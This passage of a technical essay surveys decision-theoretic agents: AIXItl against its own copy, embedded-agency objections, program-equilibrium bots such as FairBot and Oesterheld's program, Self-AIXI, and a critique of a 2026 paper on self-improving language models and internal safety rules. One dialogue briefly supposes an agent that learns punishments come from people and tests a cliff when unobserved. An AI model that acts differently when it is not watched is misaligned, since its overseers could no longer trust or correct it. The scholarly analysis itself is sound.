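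### Why no policy has time to run AIXItl

Suppose one of the policies tried to simulate AIXItl's current cycle step by step and finish within that cycle. The policy's own steps are part of that cycle, so it fails for the same reason as the program that waited for a guest with its own text and input, whatever l and t are. (The time hierarchy theorem puts a similar limit on general methods of prediction.)

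A policy could still simulate AIXItl, but only with an enormous delay. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a policy that spent all its time on the simulation would first need about 10^31 cycles for the proofs, and then about a million cycles to simulate each AIXItl cycle.

Length is much less of a problem than time. AIXItl's text is short because it doesn't list the policies, and it grows only in proportion to the number of digits in the limits. If l is a million, a policy can easily contain the full text of AIXItl, but it can't run it in time.

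### The challenge

Yudkowsky told the list that he had a challenge that AIXItl would fail but people could pass, using a kind of reasoning that AIXItl lacked. He said the challenge was physically possible to set up and resembled situations that matter in the real world. Success was measured only by reward, so nobody could object that he was penalizing AIXItl for having the wrong values.

Shane Legg, another member, guessed that the challenge was to judge mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's. Yudkowsky said it was not. Unlike Lucas, he thought Gödel's theorem gives people no advantage over machines, because the axioms can prove that if they are consistent, Gödel's formula is true. People believe the axioms are consistent because nobody has found a contradiction yet, and AIXItl can also generalise from experience. He expected it to do far better at such a test than people with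 the same limits on length and time.

Later accounts of the exchange describe the challenge as a *Prisoner's Dilemma* against a copy. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With typical rewards, the agent gets:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the copy does, the agent gets more by defecting. But if both defect, each gets 1, and if both cooperate, each gets 3.

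Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, saw no physically possible problems that people could solve easily and AIXI could not solve even in principle, and he did not believe any existed. He added that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was AIXI's decision process, which could not handle what he called Golden correlations. He had explained these to only two other people, so the list had not seen the theory behind his general claim, but anyone could check the example of the game.

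Yudkowsky gave part of the theory in a reply to Wei Dai, who had asked about *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason in the same way should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. Dai understood that game theorists did not generally accept this idea, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute that. He argued from a rule that Dai had stated, which weights each possible state of the world by how probable it would be if the agent chose a given action. Two distant physical processes can carry out the same mathematical pattern, in which case both cooperate or both defect, depending on the pattern's output. An agent that weights its outcomes this way compares the reward for mutual cooperation (3) with the reward for mutual defection (1) and cooperates, even if it cares only about its own reward.

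The match need not be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s. Cooperating then gives 3s on average and defecting gives s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

### Knowing the copy's move without running it

The dispute involves three separate claims: an agent cannot run its copy in time, it can know without running the copy that their outputs will match, and AIXItl's way of choosing cannot use that knowledge. The first claim is correct for AIXItl, as the step count shows, but it does not by itself determine whether AIXItl can cooperate.

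An agent can tell that the two outputs match if it knows that the two programs have the same text and input and that neither uses randomness. It can compare the texts character by character in a tiny fraction of the time needed to run the programs. This shows that the outputs are equal, but not what they are. That is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because only two results are then possible, 3 each or 1 each.

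A policy inside AIXItl could also encode this. It could even derive that if it makes the highest claim, the copy will select the same policy and so take the same action.

### What AIXItl can do with the match

The difficulty comes from the formula for V, which varies the policy p while keeping each environment program q fixed. If q contains the copy as a separate computation, the copy's move is the same for every p. Let c be the share of the total weight on programs where the copy cooperates. If the game is played once, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c), so defecting is always worth 1 + c more.

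So a sum over programs of this kind favours defection, even if a proof shows that the two moves must match. One of the two actions it compares is an action that AIXItl will not take, and in that case the formula leaves the copy's move where it was. (AIXItl compares claims and not values, so a cooperating policy might win because no defecting policy could prove a high enough claim in time. That would be an accident of the limits.)

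But the sum also covers other programs. In Hutter's model, the environment reads the agent's action before it replies, so in some programs the other player simply repeats whatever the agent has just done. Let m be the share of the weight that belongs to these mirror programs, and let c now be the share of the remaining weight where the copy cooperates. Cooperating has the higher value if

2m > (1 − m)(1 + c).

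If c is 0, m has to be more than a third. If c is 1, it has to be more than a half.

If the game is played many times, m can grow. Both players have had the same inputs, so they always make the same move. If AIXItl tries cooperating in one round, the copy does too, which rules out every program where the copy always defects. The mirror programs remain, as do those that contain AIXItl's text and compute the copy's move separately. Mirror programs can be much shorter, and one that is 100 bits shorter has 2^100 times as much weight. The formula for V would then favour cooperation, but on the false assumption that the agent's action causes the copy's.

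AIXItl might never try cooperating, though. Whether it does depends on its initial weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that if we measure intelligence using one language and give AIXI another, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that AIXI's formula has no direct way to use the fact that two computations are the same, but this doesn't mean that AIXItl fails every game against its copy. A later critic complained that Yudkowsky was judging agents on a hand-picked set of games. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard choice, but a result about one round of it doesn't show what happens over a thousand rounds.

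### An agent outside its own world

In the game, AIXItl's formula treats the copy as part of the environment and AIXItl itself as outside it. Critics later turned this into a more general objection. Hutter gives the agent and the environment "mutually inaccessible work tapes", so nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. A real AI would run on a computer that the rest of the world can heat, damage or switch off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists what such an agent would need, including models small enough to fit inside the world they describe and a way to reason about itself as a physical system made of parts.

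In the usual example, an AIXI-like agent might drop an anvil on its own computer because its model doesn't represent its future actions as depending on the computer. In Rob Bensinger's dialogue about this problem, an invented defender called Xia suggests repairs, and a character called Rob rejects them. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* is an early version of the dialogue.

Xia proposes a scanner that moves over AIXItl's transistors and reports their states to AIXItl as part of its input. Rob answers that AIXItl could learn to predict the scanner's reports without learning that damage to the transistors would damage its own memory. Xia then proposes punishing AIXItl whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as a cliff. Rob replies that it would notice that the punishments come from people pressing a button, and might test the cliff when nobody was there.

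These replies show that AIXItl could learn the wrong lesson, but not that it would. A person who had never seen anybody fall might also test the cliff. Rob's stronger point is that people can learn about death from what happens to others because they see themselves as the same kind of being, a step that AIXI's reasoning lacks.

Rob also argues that AIXItl cannot represent others like itself, because its limits exclude hypotheses as large as another AIXItl. This is wrong about Hutter's final design, where l and t limit the policies but the value V still covers environment programs of every length and running time. The argument would be right about an earlier design in the same paper, which also limits the environments. Hutter set that design aside because it chooses by brute-force search. In chess, for example, it was only guaranteed to beat other brute-force players with the same time limit,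 and those play badly.

In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to make the objection more concrete by describing games that a physical AIXItl would lose. In one, the agent could win only by changing its own program to commit itself in advance. Another involved the heat its hardware gave off. If AIXItl's output only drives a robot's motors, it cannot change its program. If the output can also rewrite the program, the machine may stop being AIXItl after its first action, and Hutter's theorem no longer applies to it.

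One critic argued that the problem was the wiring, not the agent, since a robot that cannot turn right will fail some tasks however good its program is. The critic added that people would do badly at these games too, because nobody can decide to stop their brain from producing heat. Soares replied that the comparison with people was irrelevant, because he was denying only that AIXItl is an ideal agent. That claim is correct, because Hutter's guarantee covers agents whose only contact with the world is through their inputs and outputs, and a physical machine always has other contact with it.

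Another critic proposed running AIXItl as a virtual program. In each cycle, AIXItl would write a new program for the robot in a language where every program halts. The robot would run that program and then restore AIXItl from a backup. This would let AIXItl rewrite the robot's behaviour without destroying itself, as long as nothing interfered with the backup. The critic accepted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die.

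### Hutter's reported reply

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice, according to someone who discussed it with him. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write on paper and read the result. From many such observations, it would build a model of its own body and hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

This answers part of the objection. An agent that has seen its arm break and stop working can predict that a broken arm will earn it less reward, whether or not it models the arm as its own. But the exception matters, because the anvil would destroy the part that produces the actions. One participant in the debate over Soares's games, who had defended AIXI, identified this as the gap. However detailed a simulated world is, it calculates what reaches the agent's input wire, and the formula then sets the output wire to whichever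 action is under consideration, even if a simulated anvil has crushed everything between the two wires.

AIXI's formula can represent endings to some extent, because some environment programs eventually stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter note that the mathematics allows for this by letting the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. But the agent still needs a reason to connect such an ending with the anvil.

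*AIXI and Existential Despair* predicts nearly the opposite failure. It considers a physical approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box, connected to the world by an input and an output. The agent would probably discover that ordinary physics explains everything, including its own computer. A program that simulates the computer can predict the box's output, so it doesn't need to be given the agent's action. If such programs get most of the weight, nearly all of the agent's model implies that its choices make no difference. Its behaviour would then depend on whichever unlikely programs still respond to its actions, and could become completely erratic.

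The anvil argument assumes that the agent always models its actions as effective, while the despair argument assumes that it stops doing so. Both could be right, because they describe different approximations of AIXI, or the same one after different experiences. But neither prediction follows from the definition of AIXI alone.

### What the 2025 theorems support

Wyeth and Hutter set out to formalize these objections. They study *joint AIXI*, a variant that models the agent's actions in the same way as its inputs. Its model is a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each generate the whole history, actions included. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's action well, even if it doesn't help predict the environment. This makes an action evidence about the world, much as in Yudkowsky's reply to Dai. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, in which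 the agent judges an action by what would probably be true if it took that action.

The test case is a deliberately simple environment that repeats the agent's action back to it, as a copy does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For some endless sequence of actions, joint AIXI provably never fully learns to expect the echo. The probability it gives the whole series of inputs shrinks to zero as the series gets longer. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions, so its confidence in the next echo approaches certainty.

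The proof treats the actions as if an opponent had chosen them. Wyeth and Hutter do this because joint AIXI's own choices fall outside the hypotheses in its model, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those choices. No program can produce the sequence that causes the failure, and joint AIXI may never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well when it chooses its own actions.

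They also prove that a small correction is enough for any deterministic environment. It rescales the probabilities of the possible next inputs to add up to 1, which removes the probability that the history will stop. The corrected model learns to predict every such environment, whatever the actions are. This includes the echo, so the uncorrected model's mistake must have been to keep giving too much probability to the history ending, not to the wrong reply. This is the opposite of the failure that critics attribute to this type of agent, which is being unable to represent its own end.

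These theorems support a limited form of one of the charges. If we simply add the agent's actions to what AIXI has to predict, it can fail to learn something very easy. The theorems don't show that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself, that it could never improve its own program, or that it would defect against a copy. AIXI also has no exact model of itself among the environments it considers, but that follows from Leike and Hutter's earlier result on computability.

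One response is to give up the separation between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines an agent whose environment computes it and can modify it. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They accept that this seems to capture every problem of living inside the world, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They prefer a version of AIXI that has a reflective oracle and whose choices are no harder to compute than the environments in its model.

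## Agents that simulate or learn models of agents like themselves

An agent can check whether its opponent is an exact copy by comparing their texts. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee independently used this check to write the same program for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before it moves. The program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

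CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text, so one extra space in the opponent's text makes it defect. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula, so the two versions would have defected against each other. A more useful program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written.

### Programs that wait for each other

A program can find out its opponent's move by running the opponent, and then copy that move. This works against an opponent that moves without simulating anything. But if both players submit programs that simulate and copy each other, neither program ever moves, because A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and each run waits for the one inside it.

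The step-counting argument for a program that simulates itself on the same input and waits for the simulation to finish also applies here, because A has to carry out every step of the copy of A two levels down, plus at least one more.

### Cooperating now and then without looking

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, found a simple repair. He explained it in a podcast interview with Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. The program has two instructions:

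1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's text, and make the same move.

Suppose that both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first run always takes place, the second takes place with probability 0.95, the third with probability 0.95², and so on. The expected number of runs is therefore

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20.

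On average, that is one real run and 19 simulated ones. Only about 0.6% of games take more than 100 runs, and the probability that the chain never ends is zero.

Both programs cooperate. In each player's chain of nested runs, the innermost run cooperates outright, and each outer run copies the move of the run inside it, up to the real run. This works even though the two chains usually have different lengths.

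The guests in a chain can have the same text and input as the host, but with independent random draws their *runs* can differ. The proof that a waiting host never halts assumed a deterministic program, whose guest must take exactly as many steps as the host. With independent draws, a guest can finish sooner. If the guest had to repeat the host's draws, the repair would fail, because a host that drew "simulate" would run a guest that also drew "simulate", and so on forever.

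The program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. It cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. With the rewards used earlier, that opponent gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 against it, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. A larger ε would save time but weaken the incentive to cooperate. With these rewards, once ε is above a third, an opponent does better by defecting occasionally than by always cooperating.

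Twenty runs take little time only if each one runs at full speed. If each program instead interprets the other with a tenfold slowdown, each step of the 14th run takes 10^13 host steps, and about half of all games have at least 14 runs. The average running time is then infinite, even though the program halts with probability 1. The instruction that Jones and his colleagues added to their language would avoid this, because it lets a program call the interpreter that is already running it. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could instead detect the pattern and draw the number of levels at random without making the calls. For this program, the compiler could even determine that every chain ends in cooperation.

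Oesterheld's design resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and the simulated move corresponds to the opponent's last move. Any other strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program in the same way.

### More players, and which outcomes are possible

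With a third player, this method usually never finishes. Each program has two opponents and has to simulate both of them, so each run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 more on average. The number of runs nearly doubles at each level, and the probability that they all finish is about 5%.

In later work with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld solved this by giving all the players the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each run reads the first number on its list. If the number is below ε, the run makes its opening move and halts. Otherwise, it deletes the number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. Runs at the same level have the same list, so if one stops there, they all do.

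This is recursion on a smaller input, as in the factorial program. If the first number below ε is 20th on the host's list, it is 19th on the guests' lists, 18th on their guests' lists, and so on until it comes first. With three players, the number of runs can double at each level, but at most three runs at any level are different. Programs that stored their results would not have to repeat the duplicates.

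A program can also delete two numbers from the list before running its opponents, to find out what they would have done a round earlier. This allows strategies that depend on more of the past, such as cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever.

With a shared list, these programs can sustain the same outcomes as programs that compare texts. An outcome is possible if every player gets more than they would if the others punished them as harshly as they can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so the harshest punishment leaves them with 1. Mutual cooperation is possible, but so is an arrangement where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

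Fewer outcomes are possible if each player has only private random numbers. Suppose two players can deter a third, Alice, only by punishing her together, and Alice defects rarely and at random. The two players simulate her with different random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. The player who sees her defect then punishes her alone, which does not deter her.

A shared list avoids this but requires more agreement in advance. The players need to use the same list in the same way, and they may have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers. If they choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the results about repeated games no longer apply.

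### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. LaVictoire and colleagues define FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Löb's theorem, which guaranteed that a program could find a proof of its own output, also resolves the apparent regress between two FairBots that each search for a proof about the other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

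1. If B is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
4. Both FairBots therefore cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include a common core in which the argument works. But the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that they both defect.

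FairBot as defined is not an ordinary program, because no program can always tell when no proof exists. A practical version has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed that such versions still cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Searching for proofs is slow, and many real programs may be too complicated to prove much about. Filan gives neural networks as an example, since it may be easier to run one than to prove what it will do. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that efficiently works out how two agents like FairBot will play, but it only accepts agents written as formulas about provability, not arbitrary program texts.

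Programs of the two kinds can cooperate with each other. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's program, because his program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's.

### Opponents that cooperate with everyone

FairBot and Oesterheld's program both cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. They get 3, although they could safely defect and get 5. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

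For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent, but arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with itself.

The table gives each program's move against four opponents:

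| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | Copy with an extra space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.05 | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

It is not obvious that a program should defect against CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that it should, because even a cold virus is a CooperateBot under a loose enough description, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate with a virus. Filan made a similar point, and Oesterheld replied that a player might have submitted CooperateBot for strategic reasons. The player could choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the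 first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot then can't tell whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that the second program is running to test it. If it defects in the simulation, the second program will defect against it. Whether defecting is worth the risk depends on how likely it is that the other player chose from such a list.

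### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning them

An agent that can't read its own code, or doesn't have time to run it, can still learn to predict its own actions from its past ones. AIXI has no such self-model and replans all its future actions after every observation. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

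Self-AIXI uses two weighted mixtures. The first contains possible environments, as AIXI's does. The second contains possible policies, and a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. In each cycle, Self-AIXI does the following:

1. For each available action, estimate the total future reward from taking that action now and then acting as the mixture of policies predicts. (Later rewards count for less.)
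2. Take the action with the highest estimate.
3. Observe the result, and update both mixtures.

The second step often finds a better action than the self-model predicted. The self-model then learns from this action, so its later estimates reflect the improvement, and the agent can improve on those too. This self-model is coarser than an exact guest because it only has to predict the agent's actions, not the steps of the computation that produces them.

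Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between the future reward Self-AIXI can expect and the best it could expect by AIXI's standards shrinks to zero, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. They make three assumptions:

- The true environment is in the mixture of environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the mixture of policies.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected shortfall from the best possible reward must not be much larger after actions it avoids than after the actions it takes.

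They have not proved that Self-AIXI meets the third condition, but they conjecture that it does except in exotic cases. An example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. The left door pays 1. The right door pays nothing, but leads to a room where the agent can collect 10 or walk away. If the self-model predicts only a 5% chance that the agent will collect the money, the right door seems worth about 0.5, so the agent goes left. In the room, the agent would in fact collect the money, because it would be choosing between 10 and nothing. But it never enters the room, so the self-model's prediction may never be corrected.

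The second assumption is also hard to meet. Catt and colleagues note that we can add a missing hypothesis to a mixture by giving it some weight. But adding Self-AIXI's policy to the mixture of policies changes the agent's predictions about itself, which can change the policy. The mixture has to contain the policy that results from using it, and they leave to future work which mixtures do. The reflective oracles of Wyeth, Hutter and their colleagues solve a similar problem, but no ordinary program can replace one.

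Self-AIXI is as incomputable as AIXI when its mixture of environments is large enough to be universal. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can work in practice, though the experiments do not test the theorem's assumptions.

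### A world that does not wait

In AIXI's model, the environment waits for however long the agent takes to compute. A real agent could benefit from more computing power, but it may have to decide whether to acquire that power before it can simulate how it would use it. Hibbard points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that "the environment will not wait" for the agent to finish such a simulation.

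His solution is for the agent to learn how well its past actions turned out. After each action, the agent adds up the utility it has received since then, giving later utility less weight, and scales the total to estimate the utility over an endless future. For example, suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the utilities since some action are 0, 1 and 1. The sum is 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and dividing by 1 − 0.5³ gives about 0.86, where the highest possible value is 2. The agent adds these values to its record of observations and learns a model that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

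This agent doesn't need to know its own text or its future form. If it usually did better after gaining memory, it can learn to seek more memory without simulating its improved self. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose ratings vary regularly enough with search depth that people can predict a program's rating before building it. But he does not prove that his agent will learn such patterns. A pattern that holds for small increases in memory might fail for an increase much larger than any the agent has experienced.

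In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers build time pressure into their model. They represent the agent and the environment as *Moore machines*, which have finitely many states and produce an output in every cycle. The two machines run in lockstep, so if the agent spends many cycles on a calculation, the environment receives either the agent's last output or a provisional one in the meantime.

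Zimmermann and colleagues point out that when the environment doesn't wait for an agent, the agent can improve by finding the same action more quickly. In such an environment, two programs that simulate each other and wait forever for an answer would still have moves in the game, because their last outputs would stand. If both had last output "cooperate", they would go on cooperating. A Moore machine has a fixed number of states, so by the counting argument it can't run a complete copy of itself and still have room for independent work.

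### The recursion theorem and language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply the recursion theorem to AI systems that try to improve themselves. They suggest that such a system must pass an "introspection threshold" before it can keep improving without human help, and they find no evidence that current language models have passed it.

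They use "introspection" in two ways. In their formal definition, a program introspects if it simulates its own text for at most T steps. The program that ran itself for 1,000 steps did this, though the copy it simulated got no further than writing out its own text. Their informal definition demands much more, since a system must simulate itself accurately enough to find and correct its own faults. The recursion theorem guarantees that programs meeting the formal definition exist, but the threshold is plausible only under something like the informal one.

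They drew their evidence from other researchers' studies and collected no new data. They judge that language models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour poorly, detect their errors unreliably, and make only shallow changes to themselves. No measured threshold or common scale supports these judgements. The studies of self-prediction also conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model was better at predicting its own behaviour than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to strings of text with what the models said about those strings. They concluded that any match came from similarities between models, not from special access to their own workings.

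Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which self-improvement soon stalls, but some of these date from 2023 and 2024 and may not apply to newer systems. The stalling could also have causes other than a lack of introspection. They point out that training models on the output of earlier models can degrade them, and that this would happen even to a system with a perfect self-model. None of the studies they describe compares systems that differ only in introspection. They accept that their review does not test the theory directly, and that their judgement about current models does not follow from the recursion theorem alone.

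The mathematics has problems too. Zhang and colleagues define a self-improving program ω as one that computes the same function as M(V(f_T(ω))). Here f_T simulates a program for up to T steps, V evaluates the result, and M uses the evaluation to modify the program's text. Taken literally, this definition requires the modified program to give the same answers as ω, so the modification improves none of them. The virus that added one to every answer had a similar fixed point, a program that never halted.

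They need a program that *outputs* its modified text, as their appendix describes. The form of the recursion theorem used earlier, e(d) = p(e, d), supplies such a program if p does the simulating, evaluating and modifying. But the theorem holds for any computable rule M, including one that makes every program worse.

The theorem also does not show that introspection is *necessary* for self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues try to prove part of this separately, arguing that a system able to make any chosen change to its own text must be able to produce the whole text. But they assume that the system outputs a complete new text each time. A program that can write to its own memory could change one number and leave the rest alone. For example, it could calculate π to n digits, add one to n, and repeat, improving in a small way forever without simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues could object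 that its method of improving never gets better, but a program could also edit the part of its text that contains the method without producing a copy of the rest.

Another of their theorems states that a self-improving program of their kind can reach every possible text through a series of modifications. They infer that no safety rule inside the program is secure. But the proof replaces the program's modification rule with one that goes through all possible texts, while their definition requires each program to use the rule it already has. A program whose rule leaves its text unchanged never reaches any other text. If the modification rule never edits itself or the lines containing the safety rule, those lines stay the same in every later version. Keeping safeguards outside the program may still be wise, since it can be hard to know what a complicated modification rule will do, but the theorem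 does not show that internal safeguards must be insecure.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a language model can only approximately represent its own *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because they are numbers and not symbols. But a computer stores the weights as a finite string of bits, which a program can copy exactly. A program containing a language model could store the weights once, as data, and write them out in quotation marks, as the self-printing program did with its string d. It would then have its full text, and with enough memory it could run that text for T steps. This would meet the formal definition of introspection, but the model might be no better at finding its own mistakes.
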